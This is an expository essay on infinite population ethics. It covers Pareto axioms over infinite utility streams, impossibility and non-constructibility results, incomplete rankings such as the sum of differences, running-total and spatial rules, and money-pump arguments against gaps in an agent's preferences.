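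The exact condition, found by Dubey and Mitra in 2011, is that Y must not contain a *copy of the integers*. A copy is a set of levels ordered like ..., -2, -1, 0, 1, 2, ..., so that one can climb or descend forever, one step at a time. The set {1, 2, 3, ...} contains no copy because every descent ends. The numbers from 0 to 1 contain one, such as ..., 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ....

Dubey and Laguzzi asked in October 2026 whether one could strengthen weak Pareto slightly without excluding any more sets of levels. Under their *almost weak Pareto*, a stream is better if no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. The condition on the set of levels, Y, is the same as for weak Pareto.

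| Axiom | Who has to gain, if nobody loses | Utility levels that allow a number | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | Anyone | None, if there are at least two levels | Basu and Mitra, 2003 |
| Infinite Pareto | Infinitely many | None, if there are at least two levels | Crespo and colleagues |
| Upper asymptotic Pareto | A share that keeps returning above some positive level | None, if there are at least two levels | Dubey and colleagues, 2020 |
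| Lower asymptotic Pareto | A share that eventually stays above some positive level | Any finite set | Petri, 2019 |
| Density-one Pareto | A share that approaches 100 per cent | Any finite set | Petri, 2019, and Dubey and colleagues, 2021 |
| Almost weak Pareto | All but finitely many | Any set without a copy of the integers | Dubey and Laguzzi |
| Weak Pareto | Everyone | Any set without a copy of the integers | Dubey and Mitra, 2011 |

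The condition in the last two rows also determines whether weak Pareto and full anonymity are compatible. If Y contains no copy of the integers, Dubey and Laguzzi's function satisfies weak Pareto and gives a stream the same value after any rearrangement, even of infinitely many entries. If Y does contain a copy, the example from Hamkins and Montero shows that weak Pareto and full anonymity contradict each other.

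### Counting from the bottom

For Y = {1, 2, 3, ...}, Dubey and Laguzzi start from a simple comparison. Count the 1s in each of two streams, and rank the stream with fewer of them higher. If the counts are equal, count the 2s, then the 3s, and so on. Once a level occurs infinitely often in a stream, treat the counts for all higher levels as infinite too. These streams are in order from best to worst, except that the last two tie:

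| Stream | Number of 1s | Number of 2s | Number of 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3, 3, ...) | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| (2, 2, 2, 2, ...) | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| (1, 1, 1000, 1000, ...) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 5, 1, 5, ...) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Without the last step in the rule, improving (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) to (2, 1, 1, 1, ...) would lower its rank, since both streams have infinitely many 1s and the second has one more 2.

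The comparison satisfies almost weak Pareto. Suppose that nobody is worse off in one stream than in another, and that everybody is better off from some place onwards. Let L be the lowest level in the better stream from that place onwards. Only finitely many of the better stream's entries are below L, since they all come before that place. The worse stream is also below L in each of those positions. It has at least one more entry below L, because from that place onwards it is lower wherever the better stream is exactly at L. So the better stream has fewer entries below L, and it never has more entries below any other level. The first difference in the counts must therefore favour the better stream.

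The comparison still has to be turned into a number, which isn't always possible for rules that look at a first difference. Dubey and Laguzzi use benchmarks. A benchmark is a finite list of counts followed by infinite counts for all higher levels, such as two 1s and infinitely many of everything higher. Because a finite list of whole numbers determines each benchmark, the benchmarks can be numbered first, second, third and so on. Whenever one stream ranks above another, the better stream equals or beats some benchmark that the worse one doesn't. For instance, a stream with one 1 beats the benchmark with two 1s, but a stream with three 1s doesn't.

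The value of a stream is then the sum of 1/2 if it equals or beats the first benchmark, 1/4 if it equals or beats the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. The total is never more than 1. When one stream is better than another, its sum includes every amount in the other's sum, plus the amount for at least one more benchmark.

This function improves on an older one by Dubey and Mitra, which takes a weighted average of a stream's infimum and supremum. The older function gives (1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ...) and (1/2, 3/4, 4/5, ...) the same value, since both have infimum 1/2 and supremum 1. If we delete their shared first entry, the older function ranks the second stream higher. The new function satisfies stationarity, so deleting a shared first entry never changes how it ranks two streams.

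But its rankings are hard to accept as an agent's objective. All streams with infinitely many 1s tie, so half of all generations could rise from 1 to 1,000,000 without the outcome ranking any higher. Almost weak Pareto permits this because infinitely many generations stay where they were. Such ties would also be common in practice. If each generation independently has even a small fixed chance of ending up at the lowest level, infinitely many almost certainly will, and the function gives an agent no reason to prefer one such outcome to another.

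The rankings are also extreme when the streams contain finitely many 1s. The stream (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) ranks above (1, 1, 1000, 1000, ...), so raising the second generation from 1 to 2 outweighs a loss of 998 for every later generation.

If the levels are -1, -2, -3 and so on, Dubey and Laguzzi invert the construction, which moves the ties to the top of the ranking. All streams with infinitely many entries at -1 are then equally good, so half of all generations could fall from -1 to -1,000,000 without making the stream any worse.

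### A complete ranking without numbers

One can instead keep strong Pareto and give up assigning each stream a number. Basu and Mitra's proof doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that a complete ranking would have too many separate steps to fit on the number line. In 1980 Svensson proved that a complete ranking can satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity when utility can take any value from 0 to 1.

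The proof relies on Szpilrajn's lemma, the result that every partial ranking extends to a complete one. We start from Suppes-Sen dominance using only finite rearrangements, which already satisfies both demands but leaves C and D unranked. Next, we rank C above D. By transitivity, every stream ranked level with or above C must now rank above every stream ranked level with or below D. This can't contradict an earlier ranking, because a contradiction would mean that D already ranked at least as high as C. We then repeat the step with another unranked pair.

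There are too many unranked pairs to list, so we can't reach them all by going through them one at a time. The axiom of choice solves this problem. Under this axiom, for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a function that picks one member from each. We often don't need the axiom because we can give a rule. For example, we can pick one number from each non-empty set of positive whole numbers by taking the smallest.

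With streams we may have no such rule. Suppose we sort all streams of zeros and ones into families, with two streams in the same family if they differ in only finitely many places, and we want to pick one stream from each family. Picking the stream with the fewest ones doesn't work for the family of C, because changing another 1 to 0 always gives another member with a smaller set of ones. Mathematicians have proved that the ordinary ways of defining a rule can't succeed. By the axiom, a selection still exists. The axiom also implies that we can arrange all the unranked pairs in a sequence, longer than any ordinary list.

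Most mathematicians accept the axiom, so Svensson's theorem is as secure as much of modern mathematics. It shows that strong Pareto, finite anonymity and completeness are compatible. But in 2003 Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured that nobody could explicitly describe a ranking that meets all three conditions, even if weak Pareto replaced strong Pareto. William Zame (2007) and Luc Lauwers (2010) each proved that, with strong Pareto, any such ranking must be non-constructive.

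### Why nobody can write it down

Lauwers's proof uses an idea from Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics. Dubey and colleagues adapted it in 2020 to upper asymptotic Pareto. The argument is simpler with strong Pareto, and streams from the earlier examples are enough to show how it works.

Any infinite set of switching times defines two streams, a *leader* and a *follower*. Both are 0 before the first switching time. From the first switching time until the second, the leader is 1 and the follower is 0. At each later switching time, they swap values. If every place is a switching time, the leader is C = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and the follower is D = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...).

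A complete ranking determines, for every infinite set of switching times, whether the follower is better than the leader, so it sorts these sets into "yes" sets and "no" sets. For any of these sets, we can reverse the answer by deleting some of the switching times.

Suppose that D is better than C, so the answer is yes when every place is a switching time. If we delete the first switching time, the leader becomes (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which is D, and the follower becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which is F, or C with its first 1 replaced by 0. D is better than C by assumption, and C is better than F by strong Pareto, so the leader is better than the follower and the answer changes to no.

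Now suppose that D is not better than C, so that the answer is no to begin with. Keep only the switching times 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11 and so on. The new streams are:

- Leader: (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, ...)
- Follower: (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, ...)

The leader is worse than D because it has a 1 in only half of the places where D has one. The follower has every 1 in C except the first, and infinitely many others. If we swap the first 1 in C with the 0 in its fourth place, the follower has every 1 in the rearranged C, and more. So the follower is better than C by finite anonymity and strong Pareto. Since C is at least as good as D, the follower is better than the leader, and the answer has changed to yes.

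These two steps work for any infinite set of switching times, so every such set has some infinite subsets with the answer yes and others with the answer no. Mathematicians call the collection of sets with the answer yes *non-Ramsey*, and they know of no way to get such a collection without the axiom of choice or a similar device. If we sort infinite sets by an ordinary explicit definition, some infinite set has infinite subsets that all get the same answer. An explicit complete ranking would give us an explicit non-Ramsey collection, so no such ranking exists.

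Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, reached the same conclusion through probability, by proving that a complete ranking with strong Pareto and finite anonymity can't be *measurable*. Roughly, this means that if we draw two streams at random, we can't assign a probability to the first being better than the second.

To see why the event "the first stream is better" has no probability, suppose that it has one when a coin toss sets every entry of both streams. Rearranging finitely many places in both streams never changes which is better, so by the Hewitt-Savage zero-one law the event has probability 0 or 1. The two streams play the same role, so "the second stream is better" is equally probable. The two events can't both be certain, so both have probability 0, and the streams tie with probability 1. This is possible only if almost all streams are equally good.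 But swapping 0 and 1 in the first entry turns almost every one of these streams into another that is equally good, which violates strong Pareto.

The axioms behind almost all of formal economics and all of classical analysis can therefore neither prove nor disprove that such a ranking exists, according to the abstract of *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*

Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample to the first theorem of Zame's paper in a correction with the same title, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* They find that the other results, which form the core of the paper, still stand. Zame's abstract also wrongly claims that almost all pairs of streams tie in every complete ranking of this kind. Szpilrajn's lemma can produce a ranking in which two streams tie only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other, which is almost never true of two streams drawn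 at random.

### What existence leaves a programmer with

An explicit rule can rank streams even when no numerical score can, as the first-difference rule shows. One might hope for a similar rule that also satisfies finite anonymity.

For every axiom in the table, wherever the utility levels allow no number, every complete ranking is non-constructive too, so a programmer can't write one down explicitly. Lauwers and Zame proved this for strong Pareto, and Dubey and colleagues extended it to upper asymptotic Pareto. Their 2020 paper left open the case of lower asymptotic Pareto with infinitely many levels. In 2021, Dubey and colleagues showed that density-one Pareto allows no explicit complete ranking with infinitely many levels, which in effect settles the open case because lower asymptotic Pareto is the stronger axiom. Dubey proved the result for weak Pareto in 2011, for any set of levels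 that contains a copy of the integers, and Dubey and Laguzzi extended it to almost weak Pareto.

Svensson's theorem doesn't even single out one ranking for the programmer to approximate. The proof can be completed with C ranked above D or with D ranked above C. Two programmers who both adopted "a complete ranking with strong Pareto and finite anonymity" could disagree about infinitely many pairs without either having made a mistake. Other objects that depend on the axiom of choice, such as ultrafilters, can settle more comparisons systematically, but the programmer would still have to choose which one to use.

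The programmer also cannot handle uncertainty about the ranking in the usual way. By Zame's result, even after someone has chosen one of these rankings, the probability that one random stream is better than another is not always defined, so an agent that chooses by such probabilities would sometimes have nothing to calculate.

These complete rankings all agree on every pair of streams that Suppes-Sen dominance settles using finite rearrangements, and this shared part can be written down. On every other pair, some of them rank one stream higher and some the other. The shared part is therefore only a partial ranking. Goodman and Lederman note that much of the literature has responded to the impossibility results by studying rankings that leave some pairs incomparable.

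## How far can a ranking with gaps guide an agent?

Anyone who gives up on complete rankings still has to choose a partial one. Svensson's complete rankings have little in common, and don't all agree even on how (5, 1, 0, 0, ...) compares with (3, 2, 0, 0, ...). Goodman and Lederman instead ask how many pairs an impartial ranking could ever compare. They formulate impartiality as permutation invariance, which means that rearranging two streams in the same way never changes how they compare.

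### Impartiality without an order

Neither permutation invariance nor finite anonymity implies the other. Goodman and Lederman think permutation invariance comes closer to what people mean by impartiality, because it covers every rearrangement, including those that move infinitely many entries.

One objection to finite anonymity is that it lets the order of the entries matter. It permits rules such as overtaking, which compares running totals starting from the first entry. If infinitely many people live in the same generation, nothing determines which of them comes first, so it is unclear how to apply such a rule.

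Askell adds that impartiality under fixed-step rearrangements is also too weak. It doesn't stop a rule with a shrinking discount rate from ranking (2, 1, 2, 1, ...) above (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, ...), though both streams might contain the same people with the same utilities.

Permutation invariance also has a loophole. Askell imagines a rule that ranks worlds by the happiness of whoever is born on the first day. The rule doesn't depend on who anyone is, so exchanging people in both worlds never affects its ranking. Strong Pareto over persons rules this out. Suppose Ann is born first in one world, with utility 1, and Bob is born later, with utility 0. In the other world, Bob is born first, with utility 0.1, and Ann is born later, still with utility 1. The first-day rule ranks the first world higher, but strong Pareto ranks the second higher because Bob is better off there and Ann is no worse off.

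### Why some streams must be incomparable

Askell proved that no complete ranking satisfies both strong Pareto and permutation invariance. Goodman and Lederman's version of the proof uses two infinite groups with no members in common, and a third group that contains some but not all members of the first. The ones in three familiar streams form groups of this kind:

- C = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)
- D = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...)
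- F = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)

Swapping the entries within successive pairs turns C into D and D into C, so by permutation invariance neither can be better than the other. A complete ranking must therefore rank them as equally good.

Suppose that it does. C is better than F by strong Pareto, so D is better than F too. But swapping the second place with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on turns D into F and F into D, so F must also be better than D, which is a contradiction. C and D are therefore incomparable. The same argument works for any two streams of zeros and ones if each has infinitely many ones where the other has zeros.

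Askell's own argument also covers worlds that contain entirely different people. Suppose World 1 and World 2 share no inhabitants, and each contains infinitely many happy people with utility 1 and infinitely many miserable people with utility 0. We can pair everyone in World 1 with someone in World 2 so that no one in World 2 is worse off than their partner and some are better off. For example, we can pair the happy people in World 1 with half of the happy people in World 2, and the miserable people in World 1 with everyone else in World 2.

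Swapping all the partners gives two more worlds. World 3 is just like World 1 but with World 2's people, and World 4 is just like World 2 but with World 1's people. If World 1 is at least as good as World 2, then World 3 is at least as good as World 4. But World 2 is better than World 3 by strong Pareto, since the same people live in both and some of them do better in World 2. World 4 is better than World 1 for the same reason. World 1 would then be better than itself, which is impossible, so World 1 isn't at least as good as World 2. Pairing people the other way round shows that World 2 isn't at least as good as World 1 either.

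Askell concludes that almost all pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable because, if people can have any finite utility, almost every infinite world will contain infinitely many people at each utility level. Exactly how common these gaps in the ranking are depends on how one measures a collection of worlds, and Goodman and Lederman leave that question open.

### Adding up the differences

One simple ranking satisfies strong Pareto and permutation invariance and still compares many pairs. It builds on Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan's 1997 work. The ranking compares two streams by subtracting the second from the first, entry by entry. The positive differences are the gains from having the first stream instead of the second, and the negative differences are the losses. Gains and losses are added up separately. If at least one total is finite, the first stream is at least as good as the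 second when the total gains are at least as large as the total losses. If both totals are infinite, the streams are incomparable.

The last condition is there because the sum depends on the order of adding when total gains and total losses are both infinite. The differences between C and D are 1, -1, 1, -1 and so on. If we add them in that order, the running total alternates between 1 and 0. If we take two gains for every loss, the total grows without bound, although we are adding the same differences. When either total gains or total losses are finite, every order gives the same result.

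| Pair | Gains from the first stream | Losses from the first stream | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and A | infinite | 0 | E is better |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | A is better |
| B and C | infinite | 1 | B is better |
| B and D | infinite | 0 | B is better |
| C and D | infinite | infinite | incomparable |

So E ranks first, then A, then B. C and D rank below all three and are incomparable with each other. Strong Pareto does not rank B against C, because the first generation does worse under B. The sum of differences ranks B above C, because it weighs that loss of 1 against infinitely many gains. It also ranks (5, 1, 0, 0, ...) above (3, 2, 0, 0, ...).

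### Could another ranking have fewer gaps?

Goodman and Lederman prove that, if the only utility levels are 0 and 1, any partial ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and permutation invariance leaves unranked every pair of streams that the sum of differences leaves unranked. The main step is that two streams are incomparable under any such ranking if each has ones at infinitely many positions where the other has zeros.

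It remains to show that no such ranking can contradict the count when only finitely many people do better under one of the streams. Suppose that helping Ann and Bob, by giving each of them 1, were at least as good as helping Carl, Dee and Eve in the same way. Swapping Ann with Carl and Bob with Dee, permutation invariance implies that helping Carl and Dee is at least as good as helping Ann, Bob and Eve. But helping Eve as well as Carl and Dee is better than helping only Carl and Dee, and helping Eve as well as Ann and Bob is better than helping only Ann and Bob. Together, these comparisons imply that helping Ann and Bob is better than helping Ann and Bob, which is a contradiction.

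With more than two levels, Goodman and Lederman need another axiom, *quasi-independence*. If one world is at least as good as another, and each is mixed with the same third world, person by person and in the same proportions, then the first mixture must be at least as good as the second. Given this axiom, their main theorem is that the sum of differences again compares as many pairs as any ranking can. The theorem covers all worlds in which people's utilities take only finitely many values, which can be any real numbers.

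Comparing (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) with A = (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose the first stream is at least as good as A. We can divide everyone into three infinite groups and construct three worlds that each give 2 to a different group and 0 to the other two. Each world is a rearrangement of (2, 0, 2, 0, ...), while A stays the same however we rearrange it. By permutation invariance, all three worlds are at least as good as A, and by quasi-independence, so is their average. But the average gives everyone 2/3, which is worse than A by strong Pareto.

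Three worlds that each give 2 to two of the groups show that A isn't at least as good as (2, 0, 2, 0, ...), because their average gives everybody 4/3, which is better than A. So the two streams are incomparable. With 1,001 groups, the first half of the argument also shows that (1000, 0, 1000, 0, ...) isn't at least as good as A. Many people will find it hard to accept that the verdict is the same whether the lucky half gets 2 or 1,000.

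Much of the argument here depends on quasi-independence, which isn't neutral between moral theories. Suppose that (1, 0), with zeros for everyone else, is as good as (0, 1). Mixing each of them half and half with (0, 1) gives (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1), which must then be equally good under the axiom, but an egalitarian would prefer (1/2, 1/2). Goodman and Lederman acknowledge that the axiom excludes egalitarian views, and they treat it as a natural starting point. The axiom follows from two principles about gambles, one of which is that two gambles are equally good whenever each person's expected utility is the same in both.

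Without quasi-independence, the theorem fails once there are three levels. Goodman and Lederman's example compares (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) with D. Everyone who gains gets 2 and everyone who loses gives up only 1, but the totals are both infinite, so the sum of differences gives no verdict. One can add the verdict that the first stream is better, along with the same verdict for every rearrangement of the pair, and still satisfy strong Pareto and permutation invariance. (The rule that Goodman and Lederman state for this purpose is too broad, since it would also make C and D equally good.)

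The theorem also fails if a single world can contain infinitely many different levels. One example is the comparison between C and (0, 1, 0, 1/2, 0, 1/3, ...). Under C, the people in odd places each gain 1, and the others lose 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These losses add up to infinity, although all but finitely many of them are smaller than any given positive amount. Goodman and Lederman construct a ranking that satisfies all three axioms and ranks C higher. They don't know whether any ranking compares the most pairs in this wider setting.

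### Does anything an agent does make a difference?

An agent that judges acts by their effect on total value has a worse problem than gaps in its ranking. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) considers a world with infinitely many parts (such as lives, experiences or societies) that are good by at least some fixed amount, and infinitely many that are bad by at least that amount. The total good and the total bad are both infinite. A person can add or remove only a finite amount, which does not change an infinite total, so every act has the same effect on the totals.

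Bostrom calls this *infinitarian paralysis*. It implies that causing another holocaust would be no worse than preventing one, which he regards as reason enough to reject any theory that leads to it. The problem also affects theories that rank outcomes by average well-being or give extra weight to the worst off. A theory that combines special duties with a general aim of promoting well-being would keep the duties, but the general aim would no longer guide action.

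Pascal's wager also involves infinite value, but a person can decline it by denying that they have an infinitely strong preference for heaven. Someone who holds that the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts cannot avoid infinite value this way, because on that view infinitely many good lives have infinite value whatever anyone prefers.

When an agent's acts have finite effects, it can rank its options by comparing the differences between their outcomes, since everything it can't change cancels out. This ranking of options is complete even though the ranking of worlds has gaps. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, find that many ways of extending a sum to infinite worlds also let an agent ignore whatever it can't affect.

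Summing the differences between two outcomes can fail to rank them when an act's effects never end. Bostrom describes an immortal who could have a life with daily values (3, 2, 3, 2, ...) or one with (4, 0, 4, 0, ...). Most people would presumably choose the first life. But it is worse by 1 on every odd day and better by 2 on every even day, so the total gains and losses are both infinite and the sum of differences does not rank the two lives.

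### Effects that never die out

Ordinary acts may have infinite effects, which is inconvenient for an agent guided by a ranking with gaps. Askell cites the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, who points out that the region an agent can affect is infinite in Newtonian physics, and also in relativistic physics if the future is infinite. In a talk, Wilkinson argues that ordinary acts do affect such a region, because the world is chaotic. Delaying somebody by a second on the way home can change which child they conceive, and so who all the later descendants are. Saving a life also changes how mass moves around on the Earth, which alters the pull of the other planets as though the Earth had gained or lost at most six milligrams. By Wilkinson's figures, this typically shifts the Earth by about a metre after 170 million years, and by a billion kilometres after 300 million.

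The problems of chaos and infinity can each be solved when the other is absent, according to the abstract of Wilkinson's *Chaos, add infinitum*. With chaos alone, suppose an agent can save either one person or five, and the future is long but finite. The later effects are unpredictable, so over a long enough future the chance that saving five turns out better is close to a half. But these effects average out to zero, so saving five still has an expected value four lives higher.

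This reasoning works only if one outcome is better than the other by some amount and the agent can average the possible amounts. In an infinite future, the choice makes infinitely many later people or times better off and infinitely many worse off. The gains and losses are both infinite whatever the details turn out to be, so the outcomes are certain to be incomparable and there are no finite amounts to average. Wilkinson applies Askell's four-world argument to such cases and finds the same gap under any ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and permutation invariance. To avoid the gap, he gives up permutation invariance and again compares outcomes by position.

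Michelle Hutchinson, the discussant at Wilkinson's talk, suggested that an agent unsure whether the world is infinite could act as though it were finite, because only the finite possibility gives the agent a reason to choose one action over another. This is attractive, but it needs a principle for leaving the infinite possibilities out of the calculation, and a ranking of outcomes doesn't contain one.

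### Choosing an option that nothing beats

An agent with an incomplete ranking can't always choose the best option, since there may not be one. It can instead avoid any option that is worse than another available one and choose freely among the rest. Askell examines a version of this rule based on the sum of differences. For acts with finite effects, her version agrees with the utilitarian rule of producing the most utility.

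A rule that forbids an option only when some alternative is better permits too much when acts have endless effects. Suppose an agent can cure fifty sick people, raising each from 0 to 1, or leave them sick. The choice also determines who lives in the future, and either way there will be infinitely many later people at 1 and infinitely many at 0. The two outcomes are incomparable, so the agent may do either. A third option is to cure the fifty but lower fifty of their descendants from 1 to 0. This is worse than simply curing them, by exactly 50, so the rule forbids it. But the rule still permits leaving the fifty sick. A stricter rule, which permits only an option at least as good as every alternative, doesn't help because it would forbid all three.

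One might fill the gap with something other than the value of outcomes, such as a duty to relieve nearby suffering when it costs little. The duty forbids leaving the fifty sick. Askell's objection combines it with a weak principle about outcomes, which forbids an act if some alternative would make infinitely many people better off by at least a fixed amount and nobody worse off. She makes two further copies of the choice between curing and not curing, with the later people rearranged, and offers the agent all six acts at once:

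- Cure 1 rules out Leave 1, by the duty.
- Leave 1 rules out Cure 2, by the principle about outcomes.
- Cure 2 rules out Leave 2, by the duty.
- Leave 2 rules out Cure 3, by the principle about outcomes.
- Cure 3 rules out Leave 3, by the duty.
- Leave 3 rules out Cure 1, by the principle about outcomes.

Every act is therefore forbidden. The argument assumes that the duty applies equally to all the copies and that adding options never makes a forbidden act permissible. Askell concedes that nobody is likely to face such a choice, and someone who regards the duty as absolute can reject the principle about outcomes. Still, the example shows that an agent can't simply use a duty to settle the cases the ranking leaves open, because the duty's requirements and the ranking's comparisons may together form a circle.

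A more promising way to recover the obvious verdict is to compare acts by the chances they offer of each outcome rather than by their actual outcomes. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two boxes contains stream C and which contains stream D, and somebody then raises the first entry of the stream in the left box by 1. Whichever stream that is, its improved version is still incomparable with the stream in the right box, so the agent knows that the left box doesn't contain anything better than the right box. But the left box offers an even chance of an improved C or an improved D, while the right box offers an even chance of the same streams without the improvement, so the left box is better when judged by chances. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss this puzzle, which philosophers call opaque sweetening, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*.

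Saving five people rather than one can have the same structure. Suppose the agent considers the same futures possible, with the same probabilities, whichever act it chooses. Then each possible future after saving five can be paired with an equally likely one after saving one, and in every pair saving five is better. An agent that compares chances can therefore prefer to save five, even though it is certain that the actual outcomes will be incomparable. This seems a smaller concession than caring about positions in time, but it depends on the agent having no idea how the two futures would differ. If its acts have endless effects that it can partly predict, the futures can no longer be paired this way. Tarsney and Wilkinson think such cases are improbable but possible, and that they leave serious problems unsolved.

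### Can somebody exploit an agent with gaps?

Suppose an agent is about to get C, and somebody offers it D instead. Because C and D are incomparable, it may accept. Somebody then offers it F for D, and since these are incomparable too, it may accept again. The agent now has F, although it could have kept C, which is better than F. A series of offers like this is called a *money pump*, because the loss could also be a sum of money.

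In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rational preferences must be complete. The question also comes up in AI safety, where some researchers hope to make artificial agents easier to shut down by leaving gaps in their preferences. If capable agents were bound to close such gaps to avoid exploitation, this method would stop working.

Gustafsson admits that this pump is a poor way to make money. The agent need not accept either offer, and if it stops at D, the exploiter may have gained nothing. He argues instead that ending up with F when one could have kept C is irrational, and that if a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be. But each choice was between incomparable options, so neither seems irrational by itself. Gustafsson concludes that the irrationality comes from the gap in the agent's ranking.

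The most direct reply is to give the agent a memory and a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up C for D, the agent refuses F because F is worse than C. It keeps D, which isn't worse than anything it could have had. If there are finitely many offers and the agent knows them all in advance, it can do better by choosing a plan whose outcome isn't worse than any other available outcome, and sticking to it. Unexpected offers may still leave it with only options that are worse than one it turned down, but that can also happen to an agent with a complete ranking.

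This policy violates *decision-tree separability*, the assumption that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still bring about. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies this as the assumption that all the agents in Gustafsson's argument share. Suppose two agents have D and are offered F, but only one of them has turned down C. Under the policy, only that agent must refuse F. It may seem odd that C should make any difference when neither agent can still get it.

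Gustafsson raises the related objection that agents choose one step at a time, so a requirement that rules out only the whole series doesn't identify which step to avoid. But the policy does identify the step, since it applies when the agent gets the second offer. That leaves the claim that the past shouldn't count. An agent whose ranking has gaps has a good reason to reject this claim, because its current options don't contain the information it needs to avoid an outcome that is worse by its own ranking.

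A critic may answer that such an agent has in effect completed its ranking, because after choosing D over C it refuses to give up D for F, as though D were better. For any one series of choices, an observer may well be able to find a complete ranking that fits. But if the agent had kept C at the start, or had never had the chance to get C, it might have chosen differently between D and F, so no single completion describes what it would do in all circumstances.

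Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, support the view that gaps are compatible with rational choice. They study cases in which slightly changing one of two options does not make it better or worse than the other. They find that such cases need not raise any problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only if the underlying ranking is complete. The three streams show why. If an agent's willingness to choose either of two streams meant that they were equally good, C and F would have to be equally good, but C is better.

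The policy also avoids the non-constructive ranking that a complete preference ordering over streams would require. In any finite time the agent faces finitely many offers, so it needs to remember only finitely many refusals. It can pick between incomparable streams arbitrarily, as if by coin toss, so picking D over C need not show any bias towards the people in even places. But remembering refusals protects the agent only from options worse than those it has turned down, so it gives an agent that has turned nothing down no reason to cure the fifty sick people.

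## Can the order of time, space or infinitely large numbers supply the missing comparisons?

The sum of differences leaves C = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and D = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) incomparable because the result would depend on the order in which we add the differences. But days and generations already come in an order, so we can add up their utilities from the first onwards and see which stream is ahead at each step.

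### Comparing running totals

Goodman and Lederman trace two rules of this kind to the economists Atsumi and von Weizsäcker, who were writing in 1965. Under *catching-up*, one stream is at least as good as another if, from some place onwards, its running total is never lower. Under *overtaking*, a stream is better if, from some place onwards, its running total is always higher. Two streams are equally good under overtaking if their running totals are always the same from some place onwards. (Some authors use the two names differently.)

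| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Running total of D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Lead of C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

C is never behind D and is ahead at every odd place, so catching-up ranks C higher. Overtaking cannot compare them because C's lead keeps returning to zero but never stays there.

Both rules satisfy strong Pareto, because raising some entries without lowering any others raises every running total from the first raised entry onward. They also satisfy finite anonymity, because rearranging finitely many entries doesn't change the running totals after the last rearranged position.

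Both rules rank many pairs that the sum of differences leaves unranked, such as the two lives of Bostrom's immortal, (3, 2, 3, 2, ...) and (4, 0, 4, 0, ...). The running totals are 3, 5, 8, 10, 13, ... for the first life and 4, 4, 8, 8, 12, ... for the second. The first life is ahead from the fourth day onwards, so both rules rank it higher. Both also rank (1000, 0, 1000, 0, ...) above A = (1, 1, 1, 1, ...).

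If we compare (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, ...) with (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...), the first stream's lead in running total goes 1, 0, -1, 0 and then repeats. Neither rule can rank two streams that keep overtaking each other in this way.

The extra rankings violate permutation invariance. Catching-up ranks C above D, but swapping the two entries in each successive pair turns each stream into the other, which reverses the ranking.

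Overtaking fails the same test with a different pair of outcomes. Let H = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, ...), in which every fifth person in a line dies, and let C be the outcome in which every second person dies. H is ahead from the second place onwards, so overtaking ranks it higher. The people who live only in H stand at places 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 and so on, and those who live only in C stand at places 5, 15, 25 and so on. Both groups are infinite, so we can pair off their members. Swapping the utilities within each pair turns H into C and C into H, which reverses the ranking.

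For streams with finitely many different values, the verdicts of catching-up that hold in every order of the places are exactly the verdicts of the sum of differences. Any further verdict from catching-up depends on the order, because when that sum gives no verdict, some order makes the lead keep switching between the two streams.

### Growing regions of space

Distances can be used to compare worlds even though space has no first place. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed in 1997 that we add up the value inside a bounded region, then keep widening the region by a band of constant width. One world is better than another if its total eventually becomes and stays higher, whichever region we begin with. Frank Arntzenius defended a similar rule in 2014. Wilkinson starts from a single point and adds up all the value within a given distance of it in space and time. One world is better if,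 for every starting point, its total is higher at all large enough distances. This rule gives the verdict Wilkinson wants on the line of people, since letting every fifth person die eventually has the higher total from every starting point.

One could apply Vallentyne and Kagan's rule to people arranged alphabetically rather than by distance in space, starting with everybody called Xavier and then adding the neighbouring names. But Wilkinson points out that an infinite universe probably contains infinitely many Xaviers, so the first total would already be infinite. A bounded region of space and time, by contrast, can contain only a finite amount of value, at least if value consists of something like pleasure.

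The choice of starting point can decide the verdict. Suppose people stand one step apart along an infinite line, and an act benefits everyone to the right of some place by 1 and harms everyone to the left by 1. If we count outward from that place, gains and losses always balance. If we start ten steps to the right, the gains are eventually ahead by 20, and if we start ten steps to the left, the losses are. Wilkinson's rule requires all starting points to agree, so it gives no verdict. Wilkinson finds that accepting a verdict from any one starting point would instead make the ranking intransitive.

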